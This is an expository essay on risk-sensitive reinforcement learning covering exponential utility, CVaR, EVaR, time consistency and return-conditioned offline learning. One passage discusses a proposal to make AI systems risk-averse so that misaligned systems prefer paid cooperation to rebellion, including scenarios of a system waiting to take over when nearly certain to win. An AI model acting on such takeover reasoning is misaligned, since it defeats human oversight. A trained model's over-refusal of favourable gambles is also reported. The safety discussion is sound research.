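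Learning from samples is harder, because one observed next state gives a biased estimate of the logarithm of an average. Ito and Kashima avoid this bias by transforming each value v to (e^(ηv) − 1)/η before comparing values. This removes the logarithm around the average, so single transitions give unbiased gradients. Their algorithm is a modified soft actor-critic with neural networks for the policy, Q and V, and it becomes the standard algorithm as η approaches zero.

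They trained policies to control a pendulum of length 1, then tested them on pendulums of length 1.25 and 1.5 without retraining. Policies with a higher η lost less performance. At η = 0.02 the distribution of costs hardly changed, while the standard algorithm produced a second cluster of episodes with very high costs at length 1.5.

This is weak evidence for the theory, because Ito and Kashima tested one selected policy for each η and this standard pendulum task has deterministic dynamics. By their theorem, the exact optimal policy in such a task is the same for every η, so the differences probably come from the limits of the networks or from training. Training also failed when η was above 0.03 or below −0.03, because the exponentials become extreme. A cost of 1,000 at η = 0.03 produces a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion.

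### The risk-sensitive variational actor-critic

Granados and colleagues avoid large exponentials by building the helper or the adversary into the algorithm as a learned model of the environment. Their risk parameter is a temperature, β = 1/κ. Small positive values are risk-seeking, small negative values are cautious, and very large values of either sign are nearly neutral. The algorithm, rsVAC, repeats these steps:

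1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores the transitions and rewards.
2. Two neural networks learn the probabilities of next states and rewards from the stored data.
3. Two more networks learn altered probabilities. They shift towards better outcomes if β is positive and worse ones if it is negative, with a KL penalty for departing from the first two networks.
4. The agent practises in the altered model for short stretches that start from stored states.
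5. For each simulated step, the algorithm subtracts β × log(altered probability / learned probability) from the reward, once for the next state and once for the reward itself.
6. A *critic* network learns the value of each action from these corrected rewards, and the policy shifts towards actions that the critic values, with an entropy bonus for exploration.

The correction in step 5 makes an ordinary average give the exponential-utility value. In the example gamble at β = 1, the altered model wins with probability 0.93. A simulated win counts as 4 − 1.54 = 2.46, and a simulated loss as 0 + 2.46 = 2.46. Both equal the certainty equivalent, so the critic can average them without exponentiating.

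The networks represent outcomes as bell curves, so they can't reproduce every altered distribution exactly. An imperfect altered model makes the risk attitude weaker than intended. The gamble's value falls between its mean and its true certainty equivalent, as long as the altered model does at least as well on its own objective as the unaltered odds would.

Granados and colleagues illustrate β with a choice between three actions. The first gives a reward of 1 for certain, the second gives 4 half the time, and the third gives 10 a tenth of the time. A risk-neutral agent chooses the second, which has the highest mean. By the formula, the agent chooses the third when β is positive and below about 5.3, and the first when β is between about −1.6 and 0. We can learn more about an agent's attitude from this choice than from the example gamble.

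In a grid world with a cliff, the agent sometimes moves in a random direction, and a fall incurs a large penalty and sends it back to the start. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent with β = 1 took the shortest route and occasionally fell. The agent with β = −0.5 took a long detour, and a risk-neutral agent took a route in between. Granados and colleagues also tested a version that adjusts β during training, and β reached the same value from different initial values. The average return of this version matched or beat that of competing methods, but a designer who wants a particular risk attitude has to keep β fixed.

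In a second test, an agent moved noisily in a square 14 units wide. The reward for leaving through the bottom increased towards the corners, up to 100, and the reward for leaving through a side was −100. Most episodes ended close to the side walls with β = 2, near the middle with β = −2, and in between with β = 100. Granados and colleagues call the last setting risk-neutral, but whether β is large enough for that depends on the size of the rewards. At β = 100, a coin toss between 0 and 100 has a certainty equivalent of 62, well above its mean of 50.

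The hardest tests used three simulated robots. Part of each robot's track added noise to the reward, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10. A risk-neutral agent has no reason to avoid this noise, but at κ = −0.1 the noise lowers the value of each step there by (0.1/2) × 100 = 5. Over ten runs per method, rsVAC learned to stay out of the noisy part and earned higher returns than three other risk-averse methods. One of those, mean-variance policy iteration, also avoided the noise on all three robots but earned less. The added risk was in the rewards, so the evidence for how well the altered dynamics work comes mainly from the two simpler tests.

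### Describing the attitude in words

A language model can learn a risk attitude from a written description. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) aim for exponential utility with κ = −0.01 per dollar in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. An agent with this utility values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38, so it prefers a sure $40. It still prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5.

The researchers wrote 12 versions of a "constitution", a list of first-person statements about the model's attitude to money and other resources. The model answered open-ended questions about risky decisions, and a frozen copy with the constitution in its prompt assigned probabilities to the same answers. Training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so that the model would behave as if it always had the constitution in its prompt. The training questions didn't include menus of options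 with numerical probabilities, because the main test used that format.

The results depended on the model. When the test format changed, the best versions of two Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the original format. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. Reporting the best of 12 constitutions also makes the method look better than it is. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and refused every favourable gamble in a set close to the point of indifference. All four models also unintentionally became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

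One test question shows how risk-averse the target attitude is when the stakes are high. The first option has a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and otherwise wins $28,000. The second has a 22% chance of the same loss and otherwise wins $890,000. The intended answer is the first option, although its mean payoff is about $14,000 and the second's is about $679,000.

### Which attitude to choose

Risk neutrality is a sensible default when the reward already measures what the designer cares about. If a crash is a thousand times as bad as a late delivery, the designer can make its penalty a thousand times as large, and adding a negative κ would count the crash's severity twice. A neutral agent that plans ahead also counts the future rewards it would lose after an irreversible mistake, so irreversibility alone isn't a reason to add risk aversion.

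Neutrality also suits an agent that takes many small, independent gambles. If the example gamble wins with probability 0.3, its mean rises to 1.2. Its certainty equivalent at κ = −1 is only 0.35, so a decisive agent with that setting declines it every time and collects 100 over 100 rounds. An agent that always gambles collects 120 on average, and less than 100 only about 11% of the time.

The best general argument for caution is that models are often wrong, and the adversary's guarantee limits the resulting damage. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes a separate argument about AI systems that might turn against their developers. It proposes training them to be risk-averse about resources, so that a system with unintended goals would prefer a likely but modest payment for cooperating over a small chance of rebelling successfully.

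Such payments can be small if the system has exponential utility, because that utility has an upper limit. Suppose κ = −0.01 per dollar, and utility runs from 0 for no money to 1 for unlimited money. Then $800 has a utility of 1 − e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.9997. If a failed rebellion would leave the system with nothing, it would give up a certain $800 only for a chance of success above 99.97%. By contrast, a risk-neutral system with a one-in-a-hundred chance of seizing a trillion dollars would want ten billion dollars to stay loyal.

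Critics of the proposal point out that a cautious system might wait to rebel until it was strong enough to be almost sure of winning. Some would prefer risk-seeking systems, because an early, failed rebellion would be more convincing evidence of danger than a deal. But some of those rebellions might succeed, and nobody can ensure in advance that only the ones bound to fail will happen.

The objection about stronger systems is harder to answer. If a system could take over with almost no risk, people might be the main remaining threat to its resources, and caution would then favour taking over. There is also little evidence that a risk attitude learned from small gambles would persist in such an unfamiliar situation.

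A cautious system might also avoid the risky research that people want from it. This is a smaller problem, because a system that is cautious with its own resources needn't be cautious with anyone else's. Similarly, investment firms employ traders who are careful with their own savings, and use bonuses to get them to take reasonable risks with the firm's money.

For an agent that manages someone's savings, the losses fall on the user, which is a good reason to adopt the user's attitude. Most people are at least moderately risk-averse, but they vary widely, so any single setting would take too much risk for some users and too little for others. The designer could estimate κ from the user's answers to questions about gambles. A user who considers $40 as good as an even chance of $100 has a κ of about −0.008 per dollar, while one who says $45 has a κ of about −0.004. A $5 difference in the answer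 halves the estimate, so the agent would need to ask several questions.

The case for adopting the user's risk attitude is weaker when other people share the losses. A reckless passenger shouldn't be able to make a self-driving car drive dangerously on a public road, so developers need to limit how far users can change the setting. If the agent knows nothing about its user, it should start cautious, since the user can approve a larger risk later but may be unable to recover a loss.

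## Keeping the attitude the same across stakes and stages

The exponential utility parameter κ determines how an agent treats gambles of a particular size. If the payoffs shrink or grow, the same κ can lead to the opposite choice. Under other objectives, the choice stays the same when the payoffs are rescaled, but the agent's risk attitude shifts as it collects rewards or learns the outcome of an earlier chance event.

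### The size of the payoffs

At temperature 1, an agent that conditions on success prefers the example gamble to the safe payment of 1. If every payoff is divided by ten, the gamble's certainty equivalent is log(0.2 × e^0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.094, which is less than the safe payment of 0.100, so the agent prefers the safe payment. Raising the temperature has the same effect as shrinking the payoffs. With the original payoffs, the agent switches to the safe payment at a temperature of about 7.1.

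Cautious agents have the same problem. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, warn that an agent with exponential utility may reverse its preference when someone records profits in cents instead of dollars. Suppose the gamble wins with probability 0.3, so that its mean is $1.20, and κ = −0.01. In dollars the certainty equivalent is 1.18, and the agent gambles. In cents the payoffs are 400 and 100, the certainty equivalent is only 35, and the agent takes the sure 100. The general rule, for any positive k, is

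certainty equivalent of kX at κ = k × (certainty equivalent of X at kκ)

If a change of units multiplies every reward by some factor, the designer can therefore keep the agent's choices the same by dividing κ by that factor. If the stakes really increase, the designer may want the agent to be more cautious.

With a power utility, the agent's risk attitude doesn't depend on the scale of the payoffs. Under the squared return, the example gamble is worth 1.79, and a tenth of that when the payoffs are a tenth as large. *Entropic value at risk*, or EVaR, does the same for a cautious agent. It sets a fixed limit on the KL divergence the adversary can use to shift the odds, instead of penalising each unit of it. A limit of 0.105 lets the adversary lower the example gamble's winning probability from 0.2 to 0.043, which makes the gamble worth 0.17. The adversary makes the same change to the odds when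 the payoffs are divided by ten, so the gamble is then worth 0.017.

### A temperature that changes during planning

Some planning algorithms set the temperature themselves. *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference* (Watson and Peters, 2021) studies input inference for control, a robotics method that infers the actions most compatible with a desired trajectory. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues, 2021) explains that the method alternates between inferring the likely states and actions at the current inverse temperature and updating the inverse temperature to fit the result.

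The method models the gap between the actual and desired trajectories as a bell curve. The best-fitting inverse temperature is then inversely proportional to the average cost, so halving the average cost doubles the inverse temperature. This makes the method insensitive to units, because recording costs in cents instead of dollars multiplies them by 100 and divides the inverse temperature by 100.

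However, the inverse temperature also acts as a risk parameter. Watson and Peters explain that it resembles κ, though the two don't correspond exactly, and that it must be positive, so the planner can be risk-seeking, or risk-neutral in the limit, but never risk-averse. The planner therefore becomes more optimistic about a gamble of fixed size as its plans improve and costs fall. If the correspondence with κ were exact, a tenfold fall in costs could raise the example gamble's certainty equivalent from 0.94 to 2.46.

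Watson and Peters find this optimism useful during the search because it drives the planner greedily towards the desired trajectory, but that doesn't justify keeping it in the final controller. On their two simulated swing-up tasks, planning gave better results when it ignored the noise than when it accounted for it. On the pendulum, the 90th percentile of the cost was about 17,100 when planning ignored the noise and 21,500 when it didn't. They attribute the difference to approximation errors, which grow with uncertainty. Optimism about the noise may also have contributed, but the comparison can't separate the two effects.

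### Past gains and repeated gambles

Under exponential utility, past gains of w multiply the utility of every option by the same factor, e^(κw). This factor cancels when the agent compares options, so past gains never affect its next choice.

With the squared return, by contrast, the agent's choice depends on the reward w it has already collected. The gamble's average utility is w² + 1.6w + 3.2 and the safe action's is w² + 2w + 1, so the agent gambles if w is below 5.5 and plays safe if it is above. Suppose an uncontrolled coin toss first pays 0 or 10, and the agent then faces the same choice in the same state. It should gamble after 0 and play safe after 10, but a policy that sees only the current state can't do both.

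Under exponential utility, the values of independent gambles also add up, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. At κ = −1, one play of the example gamble is worth 0.22 and a hundred plays are worth 22. Under the squared return, one play is worth 1.79, but a hundred plays are worth only about 82, or 0.82 per play. As the number of plays grows, the spread of the total shrinks relative to its mean, so this agent becomes nearly risk-neutral.

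Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove how special the exponential is. They ask which objectives *dynamic programming*, the method of working backwards from the last step, can optimise exactly in every problem with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The answer, among objectives that vary continuously with the distribution of returns, is the mean and exponential utility, along with anything that ranks policies the same way. The proof rests on two requirements:

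- Working backwards fixes the action in each state without knowing how much reward came before, so adding a constant to every return must not reverse a preference.
- It also fixes the action without considering what happens in other branches, so mixing in another possibility must not reverse a preference either.

The second requirement reduces the candidates to expected utilities, and the first then leaves only the linear and exponential ones.

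Tracking the whole distribution of future returns, as *distributional reinforcement learning* does, doesn't enlarge this class, because the algorithm still has to pick an action in each state and discard the alternatives. But tracking the distribution does help in evaluating a fixed policy. Marthe and colleagues show that the error from storing each distribution approximately grows at most with the square of the number of steps.

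The usual way to optimise other utilities is *state augmentation*, which adds the reward collected so far to the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this running total the *stock*. They prove that dynamic programming over states and stocks can optimise any expected utility if episodes have a limited length and there is no discounting. They also trained an agent to play Pong with the stock as an input, and could then make it aim for different final scores without retraining. However, the stock can take very many values, so planning requires more computation.

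Augmentation isn't always enough when episodes can go on forever. Ávila Pires and colleagues give an example in which the agent can wait, earning nothing, or press a button that pays 1 and ends the episode. The objective is to maximise the probability of a positive return. Waiting once and pressing later is as good as pressing now, so a planner that breaks the tie in favour of waiting waits at every step and never presses the button.

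### Discounting and random endings

With a discount factor γ, a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t times its size. By the scaling rule, the agent treats a gamble t steps ahead as if its risk parameter were κ × γ^t. Hau and colleagues use this to plan exactly, by giving each time step its own risk parameter, which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

Suppose γ = 0.9, κ = −1, and at every step the agent can take either the gamble, with winning probability 0.3, or a safe reward of 1. It plans to take the safe reward for the first 20 steps and gamble from then on. To follow this plan, it must keep counting steps from the original start, because restarting the count at step 20 would set κ back to −1 and the agent would choose the safe reward again.

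A risk-neutral designer can treat the discount factor γ as the probability that the episode continues, since the optimal policy is the same either way. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) shows that this equivalence fails for risk-averse agents. An agent that earns 1 per step with γ = 0.9 has a sure discounted return of 10. If the rewards are undiscounted and the episode ends with probability 0.1 after each step, the return is random but its mean is still 10. At κ = −1 its certainty equivalent is only 2.90. If the agent instead pays 1 per step, the certainty equivalent is minus infinity, because the weight on long episodes grows faster than their probability shrinks.

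Su and colleagues recommend modelling random endings directly. They prove that, with exponential utility or EVaR, some optimal policy then depends only on the current state, provided the episode is sure to end eventually and the values stay finite.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst outcomes, where the designer chooses what share to include. The worst half of the example gamble is all losses, so its CVaR is 0. The worst 90% includes half of the wins, so its CVaR is 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44. CVaR is popular in finance and engineering because it is easy to interpret. It also scales with the payoffs, and adding a sure gain to every option raises each option's CVaR by the same amount.

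Its weakness appears when chance resolves in stages. Suppose an agent maximises the mean of the worst half of outcomes. A coin toss pays 10 for heads and ends the episode. After tails, the agent chooses between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.3.

| When the agent evaluates | CVaR of the safe action | CVaR of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 1 | 1.2 | Gamble |
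| After tails | 1 | 0 | Safe |

Before the toss, the worst half of outcomes is exactly the tails branch, so the agent plans to maximise its mean return there. After tails, it reapplies CVaR to the worst half of that branch and abandons the plan. Objectives that avoid such reversals are *time-consistent*. This agent's objective is not, and before the toss the agent would give up as much as 0.2 to commit itself to gambling after tails.

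An agent can keep to the plan by remembering a target. The CVaR of a return X over the worst half of outcomes is the highest value, over all targets z, of

z − E[max(z − X, 0)]/0.5

For a fixed z, maximising this means minimising the average shortfall below z. This is an expected utility, so state augmentation can be used. In the example, any target z from 4 to 10 is optimal for the initial plan. With a target of 4, the safe action after tails falls short by 3 and the gamble by 2.8 on average, so an agent that keeps this target still gambles.

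Many algorithms instead track a risk level between 0 and 1, which changes as events unfold. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that this method can miss the optimal policy for CVaR, however finely it divides the risk levels. CVaR can be written as the mean under an adversary that shifts probability towards bad outcomes. In the true problem, the agent chooses its policy before the adversary chooses the shift. The method reverses this order, so the CVaR it calculates can be higher than any policy achieves. It does give the right CVaR for a fixed policy, and tracking accumulated reward avoids the error.

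*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) adds an example in which three different initial risk levels all lead to level 0.5 in the same state. Each initial level requires a different action there, so no single policy based on the current risk level can be optimal for all three.

### Applying the risk measure at every step

A *nested* risk measure restores consistency because it is applied at every step, from last to first, to the value of what follows, whereas a *static* measure is applied once, to the total return. With nested CVaR, the agent in the coin example plans from the start to take the safe action after tails, and does so.

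The nested value depends on when the agent learns the outcomes as well as on the probabilities of each total. Suppose two fair coins each give a reward of 1 for heads. The total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and its static CVaR over the worst half is 0.5. If the agent learns the total all at once, the nested value is also 0.5. If it sees the coins one at a time, each coin is worth 0, so the nested value is 0.

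The effect builds up over time. In their paper on discounted problems, Hau and colleagues compare the measures on the sum of five normally distributed rewards, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the rewards are independent, the static CVaR over the worst half is about −1.8 and the nested CVaR is −4.0. They also warn that nested measures can make an agent prefer a more variable return.

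Exponential utility without discounting avoids the choice between static and nested, because the two versions are equal. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that a single policy is then optimal for every subproblem. With discounting, the two versions differ. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) studies the nested version, which keeps the same κ at every step and always has an optimal policy that depends only on the state. However, the value of a gamble then also depends on when the agent learns the result. If the example gamble pays out in two steps, with γ = 0.9 and κ = −1, it is worth 0.195 when the agent learns the result after one step and 0.177 when the agent learns it after two.

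Without discounting, the objectives compare as follows:

| Objective | Same choice in other units | Same choice after a sure gain | Plan survives a fresh evaluation later | Only the distribution of the return matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst possible return | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Exponential utility | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Squared return | yes | no | no | yes |
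| Static CVaR | yes | yes | no | yes |
| EVaR | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Nested CVaR | yes | yes | yes | no |

The worst possible return has all four properties, but only because it ignores probabilities. An agent that maximises it would give up a fortune to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a penny. For most purposes, a designer who wants an attitude other than risk neutrality must therefore do without at least one of the properties.

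### The case for independence

The abandoned plan in the coin example violates *independence*, the last of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The sure 1 has a higher CVaR than the gamble, but mixing each of them half and half with a sure 10 reverses the ranking. Together with the other three conditions, independence makes an objective linear in the probabilities of outcomes.

The main argument for independence is that an agent without it must either abandon its plans or let its choices depend on things that can no longer happen, and both options are unattractive. The agent that kept its target of 4 did the latter, because that target made sense only given the 10 it would have received on heads.

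The four conditions do not determine the attitude to risk. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* adds a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, which is necessary for ordinary rewards, each depending only on the latest step, to express a goal. Under this axiom, adding the same experience to the start of two possible futures must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor that can depend on the experience but not on the futures. This factor serves as a discount.

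The squared return violates this axiom because an early gain of 10 reverses the preference between the safe action and the gamble. A cautious exponential utility satisfies it if rewards are never negative. At κ = −1, the agent ranks policies exactly as a risk-neutral agent would if each reward r counted as 1 − e^(−r) and all later rewards were discounted by e^(−r). The example gamble is then worth 0.2 × 0.98 ≈ 0.20 and the safe payment 0.63. So a designer can build this attitude into the rewards and discounts and use a standard risk-neutral algorithm that allows the discount to vary.

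*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also discusses an objective that subtracts a penalty for variance from the mean. After an uncontrolled reward of 0 or 1, the agent can choose a further 0 or 1, and a large enough penalty makes it choose whichever it didn't get before. The paper attributes this to a violation of the fifth axiom and recommends adding the past reward to the state. That fixes the example, but the variance penalty also violates independence. With a penalty equal to the variance, a sure 0 scores 0, while an even chance of 0 or 3 scores 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75. The agent therefore prefers the sure 0, even though the gamble can't give less. Mixing both options half and half with a sure 3 reverses this preference, and adding past rewards to the state can't prevent the reversal.

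Some reasonable goals conflict with the axioms. One is to maximise a delivery fleet's speed while keeping its average number of accidents below a limit. Mixing a fast policy that breaks the limit with a very safe one may bring the average below it, so mixing can change which policy is better. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the axioms exclude goals involving values that an agent can't compare or can't trade off against each other.

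The best-known objection to independence came from the economist Maurice Allais in 1953. In the usual version, people first choose between a sure $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance in the second. Independence requires people to ignore the only difference between the two choices, an 89% chance of an outcome that both options share, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

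One reply is that people dread the regret of turning down a sure million and getting nothing. If regret is part of the outcome, the two choices differ in more than the shared 89%, and independence can hold. But the reward must then depend on which options the agent turned down as well as on the money. This reply also risks making the axiom empty, since we could explain away any violation by describing the outcomes in more detail.

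Peter Diamond's objection from 1967 is more relevant to a designer, because it concerns fairness. Two patients need the only available dose of a medicine, and giving it to either would be equally good. Many people would rather toss a coin than pick one, but independence implies that the toss is no better. Here too, the designer could count a fair procedure as part of the outcome.

For an agent that acts on its own over many steps, independence is a sensible default because it lets the agent stick to its plans without remembering outcomes that could have happened but didn't. When the goal concerns the whole distribution, as with a fair procedure or a limit on average accidents, it is better to state that goal explicitly than to force it into a reward.

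### From small stakes to large ones

Even an agent that satisfies every axiom can behave absurdly if its designer infers its utility from small gambles. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

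Exponential utility shows why. An agent that is indifferent to the first bet has a κ of about −0.0009 per dollar. Its utility has an upper limit, so no gain, however large, can make up for an even chance of losing more than about $760. That threshold falls as κ becomes more negative. The user who considered $40 as good as an even chance of $100 had a κ of about −0.008, and an agent with that setting would turn down an even chance of losing $90 or winning a billion dollars.

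Rabin concluded that a curved utility of wealth can't be the main reason people avoid small bets. A more plausible explanation is that they feel losses more strongly than gains, both measured from their current position. A designer who sets κ from people's answers about small bets would therefore make the agent extremely cautious about large sums. It is safer to ask about gambles as large as those the agent will face, and to check what the chosen κ implies for the largest of them.

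## Learning from logged trajectories by conditioning on return

An agent that learns from recorded episodes can acquire a risk attitude that nobody chose, whereas a designer who sets κ knows that the agent has one. Hospitals and car makers often have large logs of past decisions but can't let a half-trained agent experiment, so *offline reinforcement learning* tries to find a good policy from the log alone. One popular method conditions on the return, but in a random environment it credits actions for high returns that were due to luck.

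### Predicting actions from returns

*Return-conditioned supervised learning* trains a model to predict the action at each logged step from the state and the return that the agent went on to collect. To use the model, the designer replaces the recorded return with a high target, and the agent takes the predicted action. After each step, the agent subtracts the reward it received to get the target for the remaining steps.

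An early version is *upside-down reinforcement learning*, in which the return is an input instead of something to predict. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines returns for segments of an episode as well as for whole episodes. The best-known version is Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021), which uses a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to process the history of states, actions and target returns.

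Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, attribute the method's appeal to its stability, since value learning with neural networks is often hard to debug. They also work out what the model learns from unlimited data. In a given state,

P(action | target) = P(action in the log) × P(target | action) / P(target)

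This is conditioning on success with a weight of 1 for trajectories that hit the target exactly and 0 for all others. Because the weight acts as the utility, the agent favours actions that are likely to hit the target. If the log of the example gamble comes from an agent that tossed a coin to choose, the results are:

| Target return | Probability of gambling | Average return achieved |
|---|---|---|
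| 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

Conditioning on a return of 4 or 0 gives the same behaviour, because only the gamble can produce either return. Conditioning on 1 gives the best policy, but the designer has to know in advance that 1 is the right target. An agent with a target of 1 would also turn down a guaranteed return of 2.

### Lucky episodes

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows the problem in a task with three actions that appear equally often in the log. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles. One gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so its losses average 6. The other never gives exactly 1.

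Take 300 logged episodes, 100 for each action. A return of 1 occurs in all 100 safe episodes and in 50 episodes of the first gamble. A model with a target of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages

(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

although the safe action would have given it exactly what the designer asked for. In three million episodes the proportions are the same, so more data doesn't help. The model learns from the 50 winning gambles, and the 50 losing ones carry a different return.

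The result also depends on how often each option was chosen in the log. If 90% of the episodes were the first gamble and 10% were safe, the model would gamble 82% of the time and its average return would be −1.86.

Sometimes no target works. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a good slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, but only one in ten logged plays is on the good machine. Out of 1,000 plays, each machine therefore produces 90 wins. A model with a target of 1 picks each machine half the time and averages 0.5 instead of 0.9.

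This second failure has a different cause. A return of 1 is the best result, and the agent ranks the machines correctly. The odds of choosing the good machine started at one to nine, and conditioning multiplied them by nine, which only made them even. Two more rounds of conditioning would raise them to 81 to one. Comparing the machines' average payoffs identifies the better one immediately.

### Goals that an agent can reliably reach

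Paster and colleagues ask which goals a model of this type can reach every time. A goal can be any feature of a trajectory, such as its final state, its return or a label for the behaviour in it. They call a goal *consistently achievable* if the agent always produces a trajectory with that feature when asked for it. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, a perfectly fitted model that sees the whole history, and a goal that occurs in the log. A goal is then consistently achievable exactly when, at every step,

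P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, goal)

So learning that an episode reached the goal must reveal nothing about the environment's luck.

To prove this, first suppose the equation holds. Running the policy then reproduces the logged trajectories that reached the goal, with the same probabilities, so every run reaches the goal. Conversely, if every run reaches the goal, conditioning on reaching it changes no probabilities, including those of the transitions.

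In the gambling task, a return of 1 fails this test because the first gamble wins half the time overall but always wins in episodes with that return. The goal "took the first gamble" passes even though it clearly isn't worth reaching, because the theorem doesn't cover whether a goal is worthwhile.

The requirement that the model is given the history corrects an earlier version, in which the policy was given only the current state. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample to that version in *Dichotomy of Control*. Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, and the sequences 0,0 and 1,1 both reach the same goal. A policy without access to its first choice picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, so half of its runs are 0,1 or 1,0 and miss the goal, even though the environment is deterministic.

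### ESPER

The theorem suggests grouping trajectories by what the agent did and then using the average return of each group as the target. Paster and colleagues call their method ESPER, short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations. It has three phases:

1. **Group the trajectories.** One network gives each trajectory a label. A second network uses the label and the state to predict actions, and a third uses the label, the history and the action to predict the next state. Training rewards the labelling network when the label helps to predict actions and penalises it when the label helps to predict the next state. The third network trains in alternation with the other two, and its aim is to make good predictions.
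2. **Average the returns.** Another network learns to predict the return from the label. It minimises the squared error, so its best prediction is the group's average.
3. **Train the policy.** An ordinary return-conditioned model learns from the same log, with the estimated averages in place of the recorded returns.

In the gambling task, the first phase penalises separate labels for winning and losing because they would reveal the next state. A label for each action helps predict only the action. With these labels, the first gamble gets the value −2.5 whether it won or lost, and only the safe action has the value 1. An agent given a target of 1 therefore always chooses the safe action.

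ESPER is risk-neutral because its second phase averages the returns in each group of trajectories. A designer could give it another risk attitude by replacing that average with the group's certainty equivalent under exponential utility.

In a deterministic environment, the next state is already predictable, so the penalty has no effect. Each trajectory can have its own label, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning. Paster and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly overall on nine datasets from simulated robots.

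### Comparing the target with the achieved return

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and *conservative Q-learning* (CQL) on the gambling task and two games. CQL learns the value of each action and deliberately keeps its estimates low where the log contains little evidence.

In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to use the rightmost column. About half of the logged games come from a near-perfect player, and half from a player that only stacks pieces in that column and relies on the opponent's lapse to win. A win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The other game is 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The agent gets 1 for making a tile worth 128 and otherwise 0.

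The table gives the best average return for each method, with standard deviations over three training runs:

| Method | Gambling | Connect Four | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return conditioning | −0.02 ± 0.24 | 0.80 ± 0.07 | 0.57 ± 0.05 |
| CQL | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.09 |
| ESPER | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.99 ± 0.03 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |

The gambling result for return conditioning is consistent with the predicted −0.17, given the large spread between runs. The Connect Four result of 0.80 is doubtful, because Paster and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that this agent averaged at most 0.2, and their version with a simpler network scored 0.24. ESPER is ahead in either case, but return conditioning beats CQL only if 0.80 is correct. Paster and colleagues also tuned ESPER for each task and ran CQL with default settings, so tuning may explain part of the gap between those two methods.

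A designer who can't test the agent needs the target return to predict the achieved return, as well as a high score. With ESPER, the achieved return followed the target from about −5 to 1 in the gambling task, and from winning 30% of games to winning 80% in 2048. With return conditioning, the agent won at most about 60% of its games of 2048, even when the target was to win every game. Training on all five million steps of the log instead of 5% of them didn't improve this, but it brought ESPER's results closer to the target.

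ESPER depends on how well the first phase works. In the gambling task, agents performed worse when their labels still helped to predict the next state. Paster and colleagues also warn that the competition between the networks can be sensitive to its settings, and that the method may fail where the environment is too hard to predict.

### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues developed a closely related method in which the label is a list of numbers summarising an episode's future. Given the history and the action, they require the label to have zero *mutual information* with the next reward and the next state, meaning that it reveals nothing more about either. This extends ESPER's condition to random rewards.

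Earlier methods limited the total information about the future that the label could hold. Yang and colleagues point out that this restricts information about actions and luck alike. A strict limit removes the information about actions that the policy needs, and a loose one leaves information about luck in the label.

Their method also learns the average return V for each label. At the start of an episode, the agent samples many labels, picks the one with the highest V and follows the corresponding policy. They prove that V is that policy's true average return if the fit is perfect and the transitions in the log match the environment's.

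The result also holds for policies that see only the current state, as long as the environment has no memory beyond that state. In the counterexample with two choices, a policy like this produces the wrong sequences, but it makes each individual choice as often as that choice appears in the log. The average return is still correct because the return is a sum of rewards for individual choices.

With a finite log, picking the highest V can bring the optimism back. A group of five plays of the example gamble averages more than the safe payment of 1 if it contains at least two wins, which happens with probability 0.26. With 20 such groups, each estimated separately, at least one would almost certainly look better than the safe action. Groups therefore need enough episodes for the luck to average out, and the same applies to ESPER.

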